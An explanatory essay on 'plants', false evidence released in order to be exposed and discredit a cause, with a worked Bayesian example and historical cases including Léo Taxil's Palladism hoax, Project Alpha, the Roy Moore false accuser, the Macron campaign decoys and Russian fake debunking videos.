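# Fabrications designed to be debunked and how AI fact-checkers should reason about them

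## What a fabrication designed to be debunked is

A fabrication designed to be debunked, or *plant* for short, is false evidence that someone releases in support of a cause, hoping that others will believe it, repeat it and then discover that it is false, so that the cause suffers. Alistair McAlpine, treasurer of Britain's Conservative Party under Margaret Thatcher, recommended a version of the trick in *The New Machiavelli*, his 1998 book of advice on politics and business. In a section on handling the media, he advises companies to provoke a false accusation against themselves and then, when the moment suits, to "arrange for the false accusation to be shown to be false beyond all doubt" (p. 176). The accusers lose credibility, and the public is suspicious of their next accusation. Cambridge Clarion's *The technique of injecting lies to discredit a story*, a web essay that reprints the passage,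 likens the effect to a rise in background noise that makes genuine discoveries harder to hear.

The passage shows that McAlpine, an experienced party official, thought the trick worth recommending, but it is not evidence that anyone carried it out.

The idea is older than McAlpine. Nietzsche wrote in *The Gay Science* (1882) that the most perfidious way to harm a cause is to defend it deliberately with faulty arguments. A careful reader can discount a faulty argument immediately, whereas a forged letter has to pass as genuine first, and other people have publicly vouched for it by the time it is exposed.

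A plant meets three conditions:

1. *False evidence.* Somebody has forged, invented or staged it.
2. *Apparent support.* It seems to count in favour of the cause, which may be a claim, a movement, a person or a publication.
3. *Wish for exposure.* Its maker wants people to find out that it is false, to the harm of the cause.

In McAlpine's version, a company fabricates evidence for the case against itself. The evidence need not be a document. For example, a firm could stage false evidence of a cover-up by shredding blank paper at midnight in view of a reporter.

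An investigator can check the first two conditions by looking at the evidence. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the wish for exposure, because it depends on what the maker intended. The result doesn't matter, so a fake that was meant to be exposed is still a plant even if nobody picks it up. If the maker wanted people to go on believing the fake, it is not a plant, even if its discovery ruins the maker's cause.

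### The four steps

Suppose the residents of a river town say the local paint works is leaking solvent into the water. The manager of the works writes a fake laboratory report that puts the solvent at forty times the legal limit, on the letterhead of a laboratory that closed two years ago. The report must look credible enough for the residents to trust it, but it must also contain a flaw that completely discredits it once someone points it out. The closed laboratory meets both requirements because few people check whether a laboratory still exists, and its closure proves to anyone who does check that the report is fake.

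Next, a *carrier* picks up the false evidence. A carrier is anyone who believes the evidence is real and passes it on. The manager sends the report anonymously to the residents' group, the group puts it online, and the town newspaper prints it. The scheme fails without a carrier, because exposing an anonymous report that no one has passed on embarrasses nobody. A would-be carrier can stop the scheme by checking the evidence first, as the Washington Post did in 2017 with a false accusation against a Senate candidate.

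The manager then exposes the forgery by showing a rival newspaper the record of the laboratory's closure. Everything he says now is true, including that the report is forged and that the residents spread it. He deceives only by not saying who typed it. A fact-checker who confirms the forgery is therefore correct, but still helps the manager carry out his plan.

In the last step, the audience generalises from the fake to the cause. A month later the residents publish readings from a real laboratory, and the town council remembers them as the people with the forged report. The manager benefits from the scheme only through this step, which he cannot carry out himself. He relies on the audience to treat one forged document as evidence about all the others.

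### Related deceptions

A fake can wreck the cause it supports without being a plant. A police officer who is sure that a suspect is guilty might invent evidence to secure the conviction. This is a supporter's forgery because the officer does not want it exposed, since discovery would ruin both the officer and the case. After exposure, a supporter's forgery and a plant look much alike, because in both cases the public sees a forgery that favoured one side, and that side now looks dishonest.

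People who plant a tainted leak also don't want it exposed, at least in the clearest examples. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton et al., 2017) introduced the term for false information planted among authentic stolen documents. Its main case began in October 2016, when the journalist David Satter, a Kremlin critic, entered his password on a fraudulent page and had his emails stolen. CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacking group, later published an altered version of a report from his mailbox about a Radio Liberty reporting project. The alterations made it look as if Alexei Navalny and other Russian anti-corruption figures were taking foreign money, and Russian state media presented the document as proof of a CIA-backed plot. Here the genuine documents help the false one survive scrutiny, whereas a fabrication designed to be debunked contains a flaw that someone is meant to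 find.

The line between these fabrications and other fakes is not sharp. Hulcoop and colleagues point out that people who spread disinformation may be content if the audience ends up distrusting all media, and exposure does not defeat that aim. They also report that staff of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign said the documents stolen from them probably included fakes the campaign had made to waste the intruders' time. If so, those fakes were decoys, though they would have been plants if the campaign had intended their discovery to discredit the whole leak.

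Hoaxes made for money or attention often don't appear to support a cause that their exposure could harm. For example, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) relied on a hidden watermark to identify a video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier as AI-generated. The video was probably made for attention, and it doesn't appear to support any cause. Some of these hoaxes do take sides, such as a political scandal invented for advertising revenue, but their makers don't want them exposed, because the clicks stop when readers find out.

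A false flag is an act that someone carries out so that someone else will be blamed for it. For example, a factory owner might pay a man to smash windows while wearing the jacket of a striking union. Unlike a planted fabrication, the broken windows don't appear to support the union's case, and the owner doesn't want the deception exposed, because the owner would be ruined if the public learned who paid. Still, most planted fabrications also rely on misplaced blame. When the solvent report is exposed as a forgery, the manager needs the town to assume that a resident forged it.

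A councillor who says that opponents of a new road want to ban cars is using a straw man, a distorted version of the other side's position that is easy to knock down. This involves no false evidence, because the councillor has only misdescribed an opinion. A fake fact-check is much closer to a plant. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* documents Russian outlets debunking "Ukrainian disinformation" that Ukraine never spread, and treats the supposed disinformation as essentially a forgery. If the debunkers forged it themselves, such a scheme can meet all three conditions. It still lacks the second of the four steps, because no carrier on the Ukrainian side believed the fake was real.

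A hoax that its author plans to reveal is another close relative. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, to publish an article arguing that quantum gravity has progressive political implications, and then announced that it was a parody. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal explains that he wrote it so that any competent physics student would recognize it as a parody. The article meets two of the three conditions, because it appeared to support the editors' outlook and Sokal wanted its exposure to embarrass a style of thinking he considered false. It narrowly fails the third, false evidence, because every work he cited was real and every quotation accurate, though he invented the connections between them and the conclusions. A hoaxer who did the same with made-up data would meet all three conditions.

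Sokal also signed the article and admitted it was a hoax, so readers knew at once who had written it and that its acceptance tested the editors' judgment. He considered himself part of the left and said he was defending its older commitment to evidence. The manager of the paint works does not tell his audience who made his fabrication or what it tests, and that omission causes much of the harm.

Finally, the liar's dividend is the benefit that a guilty party gets by calling genuine evidence fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in their work on deepfakes. They worried about a public "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence", as quoted on the law-review site Jotwell. Tesla's lawyers tried the argument in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to Βλαχάκης (2026), in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), they suggested that statements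 Elon Musk had made on camera in 2016 might be deepfakes, and the judge called the suggestion deeply troubling. The footage had been on YouTube for years. The liar's dividend doesn't meet the condition of false evidence, because only the claim that the evidence is fake is false.

Some people who wrongly call real evidence fake are mistaken rather than seeking the liar's dividend. In 1929 Winston Churchill accused the *Daily Herald* of printing a doctored photograph of him carrying a book with the title "WAR". The picture was genuine, but the University of Exeter's *Churchill refused to apologise over unfounded accusation of fake news, study shows* describes an honest mistake. Donald Trump's remarks of September 2025 are harder to classify. He said that a video of objects falling from a White House window had to be fake, although an official cited in TIME's *Trump Says Viral Video Was 'Probably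 A.I.'* said it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Newsday reported that he added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". The first remark may have been a sincere error, but the second describes the liar's dividend. Βλαχάκης summarises experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, which found that crying "fake" can work for politicians. Plants and the liar's dividend probably reinforce each other, since every exposed forgery makes the next cry of "fake" easier to believe.

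### Item, underlying claim and origin

A suspicious piece of evidence raises three separate questions: whether the *item* is genuine, whether the *underlying claim* it was meant to show is true, and what the item's *origin* is, meaning who made it and why.

People easily confuse the first two. In *The Art of Controversy*, a nineteenth-century manual of debating tricks, Schopenhauer observed that someone who refutes one proof of an assertion appears to have refuted the assertion itself, even though there may be other proofs. One of the tricks he lists is to wait until an opponent who is right chooses a faulty proof, refute it, and claim to have refuted the whole position. The maker of a plant supplies the faulty proof himself instead of waiting for an opponent to choose one.

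A forged document can make a true claim, as a case from 1961 shows. That June, Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, briefed a Senate subcommittee on thirty-two forged documents, which he presented as communist work. Four of them concerned Indonesia. Two purported to show the United States plotting to overthrow President Sukarno, and two that it was secretly arming the rebels against him. In a passage of their 1974 book *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* that Cambridge Clarion reprints, Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, and John Marks judged the Indonesian papers to be crude forgeries with an accurate message. They wrote that the CIA had supported efforts to overthrow Sukarno in 1958 and that Helms knew it.

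Those two answers don't settle who forged the papers. Communist propagandists could have forged proof of something they rightly believed, or somebody on the American side could have forged papers crude enough to discredit a true story. Cambridge Clarion presents the case as a possible use of the technique and rightly calls it unproven. The only support in the passage for the second explanation is that the papers were crude and the result was convenient for the American side, but propagandists also produce crude forgeries.

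The other combinations occur too. A genuine photograph of a queue outside a bank does not show that the bank is failing. If the manager of the paint works confesses to the forgery, the town will know who forged the report and why, but it will still have to test the river.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The answers to these questions usually come in degrees, and odds are a convenient way to keep track of them. Odds of 1 to 4 on a claim are the same as a probability of 1 in 5. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is the probability of making it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of making it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then reads:

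odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader of the town newspaper puts the odds that the paint works is leaking at 1 to 4. These are her *prior odds*. Then she sees the laboratory report. She thinks such a report had a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the works is leaking and a 5 per cent chance if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying 1/4 by 8 gives 2, so her odds are now 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. A ratio of 1 would have left her odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would have lowered them.

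Now she learns that the laboratory had closed before the date on the report. This observation has a different likelihood ratio for each of the three questions. It almost settles whether the report is forged, since a closed laboratory's letterhead is perhaps a thousand times more probable on a forged report than on a genuine one. It is weak evidence about the report's origin, because a careless resident might have copied an old letterhead and a scheming manager might have chosen it on purpose.

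She can no longer use the ratio of 8 to judge whether the works is leaking, because she calculated it for a report that was probably genuine. The new ratio is the probability that somebody would forge such a report if the works is leaking, divided by the probability that somebody would forge it if the works is not. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and her odds return to 1 to 4, where they stood before the report arrived. They should drop below that only if she has reason to think such forgeries are more common around false accusations than around true ones.

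## Cases in which the plan is on record

People who plant false evidence so that it will be exposed rarely admit it, but in a few cases the maker has talked or reporters have caught an operative at work. The evidence of intent is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

### Léo Taxil and the Palladists

Léo Taxil was the pen name of Gabriel Jogand-Pagès, a writer from Marseille who made his living from crude attacks on the Catholic Church. In April 1885 he went to a priest and professed a sudden conversion. Pope Leo XIII had condemned the Freemasons, a fraternal society with secret rituals, a year earlier. For the next twelve years Taxil supplied Catholic readers with revelations about the society. On 19 April 1897 he told a large audience in Paris that the conversion was a sham and that he had invented the worst of the revelations. A newspaper printed the speech, which Bernheim,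 Samii and Serejski translated in *The Confession of Leo Taxil* (1996).

Taxil began close to the truth. His first books on the Masons printed their rituals and hinted that the "Grand Architect of the Universe", their name for God, was really Lucifer, as many Catholics already believed. He then invented Palladism, a secret order of devil-worshippers that supposedly ran every lodge in the world from Charleston, South Carolina. In his account, its head was Albert Pike, a real Masonic leader, who met Lucifer there every Friday at three in the afternoon. An old school friend, a former ship's doctor, helped Taxil write the adventures of "Dr Bataille", a fictional Catholic who had spied on the order for eleven years. A typist, Diana Vaughan, lent her name to another character, a Palladist priestess who converts to Catholicism. For 150 francs a month, Vaughan also typed and copied out the priestess's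 letters to bishops and cardinals. In December 1895 Cardinal Parocchi sent the priestess the Pope's blessing.

Some events in the stories were impossible, such as a crocodile playing the piano, although Taxil remarked that these would warn only readers who did not believe in the devilries of other pious books. Other details were false and easy to check. Taxil published a floor plan of the Masonic temple in Charleston, which included a statue that came alive. The Catholic bishop of Charleston visited the building, found none of the rooms, and travelled to Rome to tell the Pope. The Church's representative in Gibraltar wrote that the infernal workshops Taxil had placed under the fortress did not exist either. According to Taxil, the bishop said nothing more after his return, the Vatican did not publish the letter from Gibraltar, and Vaughan went on receiving blessings.

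Others had seen through the hoax before Taxil confessed. J. G. Findel, a German Freemason, attacked it in a pamphlet, and the English writer A. E. Waite examined the Luciferian claims in *Devil-Worship in France* (1896). The Vatican appointed a secret commission. Taxil said he feared that the commission would hush up the affair, so he and the doctor staged a public quarrel to attract the big newspapers. He then sent out invitations a month before the event, promising that Vaughan would appear. Edmond Frank's *A hoax*, in the weekly *L'Illustration*, reported that the organisers raffled a typewriter before Taxil walked on alone in evening dress and announced that he had killed Palladism. *The Hoax of the Century*, in New Zealand's *Evening Star*, reported that he needed police protection to leave.

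His claim to have planned the exposure from the start rests on his own inconsistent account. He told the audience that he had joined the Catholics "a bit at random", always intending to withdraw, and that the plan grew as he went along. Later in the speech he said that he had decided to slander the Freemasons from the beginning. As corroboration, he said that when the Anticlerical League expelled him as a traitor in July 1885, he had objected to the word "traitor" and told the members that they would understand later. He said old friends in the hall could confirm this. But he might have made the same remark if he was only keeping his options open.

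The sociologist Massimo Introvigne writes in *Is Satanism Dangerous* that Taxil confessed under pressure and that his motive could have been anything from greed to a political design. The books sold well, so money explains most of the twelve years at least as well as a long joke does. The staged quarrel and the hired hall are better evidence that he wanted exposure by the end. But the fraud was already collapsing by then, and calling it a prank was the most flattering way to end it. The *St James's Gazette*, quoted in the Evening Star, remarked that "with such a liar you can never tell" and raised the possibility that the confession was itself a hoax.

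The exposure did embarrass the cause. *Léo Taxil, Diana Vaughan et l'Église romaine* (Lea 1901) opens with a priest recalling "to our shame" how widely Catholics had believed the inventions. Introvigne adds that journalists became afraid to attack actual Satanists, in case they looked like Taxil's latest victims. In effect, they treated his forgeries as a reason to doubt unrelated reports. But S. Brent Morris, who introduced the English translation of the confession a century later, complained that enemies of Freemasonry were still reusing the forgeries.

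### Project Alpha

In 1979 James McDonnell, chairman of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. Two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, volunteered as subjects and pretended to bend metal with their minds. They were working with James Randi, a stage magician known for debunking psychics. Accounts differ on whose idea the hoax was. An internal US government memo from 1983, later released by the CIA, describes a hoax that Randi designed. Storm and Peter Phillips, who directed the laboratory, say in *The Project Alpha Papers* that the two young men suggested it to Randi.

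The tricks were simple. The laboratory labelled its spoons with paper tags on loops of string. Shaw and Edwards complained that the tags got in the way, took them off, and put them back on different spoons, so the measurements before and after the "bending" came from two different objects. To read a picture in a sealed envelope, they prised out the staples with their fingernails and later pushed them back through the same holes.

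Randi told the laboratory that another conjuror would know where to look. When it opened, he sent a list of eleven precautions, including permanent marks on every test object, and offered to watch the experiments himself. Phillips declined the offer, reportedly because he regarded Randi as a showman. The intended carriers therefore had the means to find the flaw from the beginning, which the manager of the paint works would never have given the residents.

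The laboratory's staff presented the false evidence in August 1981, in a paper on the pair's apparent powers at the convention of the Parapsychological Association, the field's professional body. By then they had consulted Randi and heard rumours that their subjects were tricksters, and they put qualifiers such as "apparently" into the text. That summer they tightened their controls on Randi's advice. Shaw and Edwards could no longer produce any effects, and the laboratory stopped working with them in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax anyway at a press conference on 28 January 1983, where Edwards admitted that he and Shaw had cheated.

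The proof of intent in Project Alpha is a public announcement by the three people responsible, Randi, Shaw and Edwards. They and the university still disagree about whether anyone asked Shaw and Edwards if they were faking. Randi says he told the two to admit the truth if asked. A university spokesman said that someone did ask and that they did not own up, but Shaw and Edwards recall only hearing that there were rumours about them. Randi called the project an experiment to find out whether the laboratory could cope with magicians. The government memo, as Storm and Phillips summarise it, describes the project as a publicity stunt, although its author was also defending a secret government programme of psychic research. The hoax had to be exposed to serve either purpose. Because Shaw and Edwards faked the results themselves, Project Alpha is more clearly a plant than Alan Sokal's parody, which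 used genuine sources.

People still dispute how much the hoax proved. According to the Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*, the pair fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments. Phillips replies that his staff were deceived at first and then corrected themselves. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support him, since his colleagues presented two papers on the controlled experiments in August 1982, five months before the press conference. Phillips also says he has a letter in which Randi denies any obligation to mention those experiments.

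After the announcement, an editorial in *Discover* magazine said that parapsychologists in general ran poorly controlled experiments, and suggested that the American Association for the Advancement of Science expel their association. That had not happened by 2012. Michael Thalbourne, who joined the laboratory as principal researcher in late 1981, was never deceived, but he felt that the affair had unjustly damaged his reputation. The laboratory closed in 1985 for lack of money. McDonnell had died in 1980, so it is hard to say how much the hoax contributed to the closure.

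### The false accuser of Roy Moore

On 9 November 2017 the Washington Post published an allegation that Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in a special election for the US Senate in Alabama, had initiated a sexual encounter with Leigh Corfman when she was 14. Moore denied doing anything improper. Early the next morning Beth Reinhard, one of the reporters, received an email from a "Lindsay James", who said she might "know something" about Moore but needed to keep herself safe. The Post later reported the rest of the story in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, under the title *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore*.

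The sender eventually gave her real name, Jaime Phillips, and met Reinhard at a restaurant in Virginia. She said that Moore began a secret sexual relationship with her in 1992, when she was 15, and that he talked her into an abortion and drove her to Mississippi for it. She repeatedly asked Reinhard to guarantee that Moore would lose the election if she came forward. Reinhard answered that she could not predict the effect, that the paper would have to check the story, and that she wanted documents to support it. Phillips then asked to deal with another reporter, Stephanie McCrummen, and pressed her for the same assurance.

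Meanwhile the Post was checking Jaime Phillips's story. She claimed to have lived in Alabama only for one summer as a teenager, yet her mobile number had an Alabama area code. She also said she worked at a mortgage company in Westchester County, New York, but when Reinhard called, the company said it had no employee of that name. Alice Crites, a researcher at the Post, made the most useful find, a fundraising page from May on which a Jaime Phillips announced that she was moving to New York to work in "the conservative media movement" and fight the "liberal MSM" (mainstream media). The name is fairly common, but one of the page's two donors had the same name as her daughter.

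McCrummen took a printout to their meeting, where two Post videographers sat unnoticed at the next table. Jaime Phillips said that the job had been with the Daily Caller, a conservative website, and had fallen through. She named an interviewer there who, according to the site's executive editor, did not exist. Then she left. The following Monday, 27 November, Post reporters saw her walk into the offices of Project Veritas, an activist group that uses false identities and hidden cameras to embarrass news organisations and left-leaning groups. The Post published its account the same day and broke its promise to keep her remarks off the record. Its executive editor, Martin Baron, said it did so because the remarks were part of "a scheme to deceive and embarrass us."

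Within days, the Post reported in *Endeavor to infiltrate Washington Post dates back months*, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that since July she had joined two dozen networking groups connected with journalism or left-leaning politics and had given Post staff three different names. She had also replaced her pro-Trump social media accounts with liberal ones. James O'Keefe, the founder of Project Veritas, would not say whether she worked for him, but in an appeal to donors he wrote of an operative "embedded" with the Post whose cover had been "blown".

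Neither told the Post exactly what the plan was. Project Veritas may have wanted the paper to print the accusation so that it could reveal the accuser as a fraud, which would have discredited the paper and probably Moore's other accusers too. Or it may have wanted a recording of a reporter agreeing that the story would sink Moore. Her repeated questions about the election fit the second plan particularly well, and that plan would have worked without publication. The two plans are compatible, and in both the false accusation damages the Post only after Project Veritas reveals that it was a set-up. A Trump supporter working undercover with a conservative group probably would not have wanted the public to go on believing such a story about a Republican.

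Nothing suggests that she deliberately included the wrong area code or the invented job in her story. Project Veritas did not need a built-in flaw, because it could expose the story at any time by revealing who she was.

The attempt failed because the Post did not pick up the fabrication and printed only an article about the attempt itself. It still did some damage. Ben Wieder, a journalist at another news organisation who had met her at a social gathering, worried that reporters would now be more guarded at such events.

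### The Macron decoys

On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, 15 gigabytes of data stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, including 21,075 emails, appeared online. That night, the campaign announced that the people circulating the files had added many fakes. Mounir Mahjoubi, its digital manager, then said that the campaign had made some of the fakes itself.

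Mahjoubi told the *New York Times*, in an interview quoted in emptywheel's *Macron's False Documents* (2017), "We created false accounts, with false content, as traps." The stated purpose was to make the hackers waste time working out what was real. The newspaper reported that he declined to describe the fakes or say whether the leak contained any, but in the next sentence it reported him listing false emails by the campaign among the contents. He was clearer with a French broadcaster, saying that the leak included "information that we ourselves had sent" in retaliation for attempts to steal passwords, according to Jeangène Vilmer's *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (2019), a post-mortem for the Atlantic Council.

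By Mahjoubi's account, then, these were decoys, not plants. Jeangène Vilmer argues for a further purpose, citing a supposed campaign email about scrapping Airbus military aircraft after the election and replacing them with Boeings. It was addressed to "David Teubey" and "Greg Latache", with a copy to "Bill Trumendous" at the CIA. The first two are characters invented by a pair of French comedians, and their surnames play on slang for a stupid person and a useless one. The third is a CIA agent in a French spy comedy. He infers that the campaign wrote the email to catch people who believed that Macron was an American puppet, and so to discredit the whole leak.

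If he is right, the email meets all three conditions. It seemed to support the leakers' case, and the names were a flaw that any French reader might spot. But the jokes show only that the author knew French comedy, not that the author worked for Macron.

The number of decoys is also in doubt. Mahjoubi said the campaign had made them "massively", but his team had only 18 people, many of them busy with videos and other campaign material. emptywheel, a national security blog, suggested that French intelligence might have done the work, but this is speculation, based mostly on the size of the team and on earlier reports that the security services had been in touch with the campaign. It seems at least as likely that Mahjoubi exaggerated. The more fakes people thought the leak contained, the less they would trust the rest of it, and the campaign took advantage of this. One of Macron's colleagues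 later admitted that the obvious fakes had allowed the team to pass off genuine emails as fakes too, including one from a manager about laying off as many employees as possible after 5 May. The decoys made it easier to exploit the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake.

The hackers also appear to have forged documents. The campaign said so on the night of the leak, and Mahjoubi repeated it. A journalist who investigated the files for a year estimated that about 80 per cent were genuine, but that estimate does not show how much of the rest came from the hackers and how much from the campaign. emptywheel pointed out that by confirming it had faked material, the campaign may have weakened the case for blaming Russia, because that case relied partly on traces in the files.

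Macron won with 66.1 per cent of the vote. No one can say what the decoys contributed, since the genuine emails were dull and most traditional media waited until after the vote to investigate them. WikiLeaks, which prides itself on authenticating what it publishes, had only linked to the files, so the fakes did little harm to its reputation.

### Project Birmingham

In the same Alabama election, some of Moore's opponents ran a deception that looks like a plant but works differently. Thousands of Russian-looking Twitter accounts suddenly began following Moore, and the national press noticed. A year later, the *New York Times* obtained an internal report on a secret Democratic effort, now usually called Project Birmingham. Its organisers boasted of "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" that had planted the idea that a Russian botnet, a network of automated accounts, was promoting Moore. Doug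 Jones, the Democrat who had won the seat, asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate and attached the press coverage to his complaint (Jones, 2019).

Most of the people involved denied responsibility for the ruse. Jonathon Morgan, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm New Knowledge, admitted taking part in the project but said that the botnet "does not ring a bell" and that others had written the report. He called his part a small experiment to see how such tactics worked. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder whose money paid for the project, apologised and said he had not known about it. The newspaper found no evidence that Jones had known about it either.

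The boast calls for some caution. In the report, the organisers took credit for "radicalizing Democrats with a Russian bot scandal" but did not say whether they had bought the accounts. People reporting to a funder have a reason to claim credit for a scandal that somebody else started.

Even if the boast is accurate, this was a false flag and not a plant. The organisers wanted the public to notice the followers and believe they were Russian. If a reporter had shown before the vote that Democrats had invented the link, the story would have hurt Jones and helped Moore. Dry Alabama, a second secret project by Democrats in the same race, also worked only while readers believed its Facebook page was real. Its creators posed as Baptist supporters of Moore who wanted to ban alcohol, hoping to scare off moderate Republicans.

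The effect was probably small. Project Birmingham cost $100,000 in a race that cost about $51 million, and Jones won by 21,924 votes. An adviser to his campaign said that an operation of that size could not have had an impact, while Moore's campaign manager thought that any such thing "could make a difference".

### How the proof arrived

When these fabrications fooled people, they offered something that the people who spread them were ready to believe. The cardinals told Taxil that his books confirmed what the Vatican already knew, and Peter Phillips had a particular interest in metal-bending before two metal-benders turned up. Jaime Phillips tried the same approach by offering a second teenage victim to reporters who had just written about the first. It failed because Reinhard checked the story as carefully as she would have checked one that didn't suit her.

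The proof of intent came from admissions and reporting. Taxil and Randi confessed, Mahjoubi volunteered at least part of what his team had done, and the Post relied on a fundraising page and on reporters who watched an office door. The flaws in the evidence mostly showed only that it was false, and some of the people who found them were wrong about its origin. Findel saw that Palladism was a fraud but blamed the Jesuits, who were among its victims. After controlled tests, the researchers in St. Louis concluded only that Shaw and Edwards were much less psychic than they had seemed. An Alabama area code gave Reinhard a reason to doubt her source, but an ordinary liar with a grudge against Moore could also have had an Alabama number.

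This makes the documented cases an odd sample. Taxil and Randi wanted the credit, and Mahjoubi was talking to the press after his candidate had won. The manager of the paint works would have kept quiet. Pranksters and publicity-seekers are almost certainly over-represented among the known makers of plants, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often companies or governments use the trick.

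## Fakes made by their own debunkers and fakes mailed to fact-checkers

Nobody has confessed to making the fakes in this section, but their makers used fact-checking to spread them, which is evidence of what they wanted. Some made a fake, attributed it to the enemy and debunked it in the same video. Others sent fakes to fact-checkers and asked them to investigate.

### Debunking a fake that nobody spread

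On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, an official from the pro-Russian separatist region of Donetsk tweeted a video that he said revealed "How Ukrainian fakes are made". It showed two clips of a huge explosion side by side. According to the captions, Ukrainian propagandists had passed off one clip as a Russian missile strike on Kharkiv, and the other was the original footage, of a 2017 explosion at an arms depot.

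The depot did explode in 2017. But the American investigative newsroom ProPublica and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub found little or no evidence that anyone had presented the footage as a missile strike before the "debunking" appeared. They identified more than a dozen such videos, which had over a million views on pro-Russian Telegram channels.

Patrick Warren, who co-leads the Clemson group, first became suspicious of a video claiming that Ukrainians had doctored old footage of a military vehicle, replacing a Ukrainian flag with a "Z", the mark on Russian vehicles in the invasion. Warren had been following footage of the war closely but had never seen the doctored version, and he couldn't find it when he searched.

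Russian officials and broadcasters gave the videos a larger audience. On 1 March the state-controlled Channel One showed a screenshot from one of them to warn "inexperienced viewers" about fake images of destroyed Russian vehicles. Three days later the Russian embassy in Geneva tweeted a video that opened with the supposed Z forgery.

Warren thinks the aim was to make Russian speakers doubt real pictures of wrecked Russian vehicles and bombed cities. He said "it's sufficient to make people uncertain as to what they should trust", so the videos don't have to persuade anyone of a particular story. Some popular Ukrainian stories really were false, which helped. For example, clips of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a pilot who had supposedly shot down six Russian planes, came from a video game.

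The manager of the paint works could similarly print a leaflet that shows the forged laboratory report, attributes it to the residents and has "FAKE" stamped across it. The residents could not stop him by checking the report first, because they would never have seen it.

### Why the metadata is stronger evidence than the empty search

A video file's metadata can include the date it was created, the editing software and the names of the clips used in it. In two of the debunking videos, the metadata listed the same clip twice.

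If the debunker found a Ukrainian fake online, he would have saved it and placed it next to the original footage, so the metadata should list two different files. If he made the fake himself, he could have used the original footage twice and put a false caption on one copy. ProPublica and the Clemson researchers tested the second possibility by making a video from two copies of the same footage, and the file name appeared twice in its metadata.

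The test shows that a forger who worked this way would leave the trace they found, but not how often an honest debunker would leave the same trace, which the likelihood ratio also depends on. That probably happens rarely, but someone who had seen a Ukrainian post and failed to save it might reconstruct it from the original footage to show viewers what it looked like. If an honest debunker would leave the doubled name one time in fifty, and a forger nearly always would, the likelihood ratio is about 50 in favour of forgery.

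The empty search has a much lower likelihood ratio. A search will certainly find nothing if the Ukrainian fake never existed, but it can also miss a fake that did circulate, because its author deleted it or shared it only in a private group. If a search would miss a circulated fake one time in five, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of only 5. Only a more thorough search would raise that ratio.

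The debunking videos also cited no examples of the fakes they were debunking. This is stronger evidence than the search that found nothing, since an honest debunker has presumably seen the post and has good reason to show where it appeared.

A deleted Ukrainian post could explain both the empty search and the reconstruction, so the two observations are not independent, and it would be wrong to multiply 50 by 5 and conclude that the evidence favours forgery by 250 to 1. The case for forgery in those two videos is still strong. It is weaker for the other videos, where it rests mostly on the empty searches, the missing citations and the videos' resemblance to those two.

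The metadata also doesn't identify the maker, and ProPublica could not tell whether the videos came from one source or several. But it is unusually good evidence of intent. Darren Linvill, the Clemson group's other leader, concluded that whoever made the debunking video "created the fake and debunked it at the same time". A person who does that wants the fake exposed. In Léo Taxil's case, we have only his own word that he planned the exposure from the beginning.

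### War on Fakes

Videos like these are only part of a larger Russian effort to imitate fact-checking. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, divides the output into three types:

- *True or partly true fact-checks.* A Telegram channel called War on Fakes pointed out that a body in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops had killed civilians, lay in different positions in different photographs. This was correct, but the channel took it as proof that someone had staged the scene. In fact Ukrainian soldiers had moved bodies off the street because they feared the Russians had mined them.
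- *False debunks of real news.* War on Fakes also claimed that there were no bodies on the roads of Bucha when Russian forces left around 30 March 2022. Satellite images show bodies there from at least 11 March.
- *Debunks of fakes that nobody spread.* The videos that ProPublica investigated belong here. DFRLab found another on the Telegram channel of Russia's foreign ministry.

Only the last type can involve a planted fabrication, because in the others the debunker discusses material that really circulated. The true fact-checks probably make the others more credible, though, since a reader who checks a true one will find that it is accurate and may then trust the rest.

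War on Fakes, which describes itself as a source of unbiased information, appeared on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, and had more than 700,000 subscribers by that May. The Bucha examples come from *How ‘War on Fakes’ uses fact-checking to spread pro-Russia propaganda* (Romero, 2022), a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact of more than 380 War on Fakes articles in English. Romero found that the articles were full of falsehoods and that some contradicted each other. In March, War on Fakes said there had been no pregnant women in a Mariupol maternity hospital that Russia bombed, but an article in April mentioned pregnant women in the hospital's maternity ward.

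In the articles Romero describes, War on Fakes mostly denied real events. There is no proof that its staff made the videos with the doubled clips, but it is connected to the channels that spread them. ProPublica found such videos on a channel named after a "fake cemetery", and DFRLab reports that a channel called Fake Cemetery reshared War on Fakes posts.

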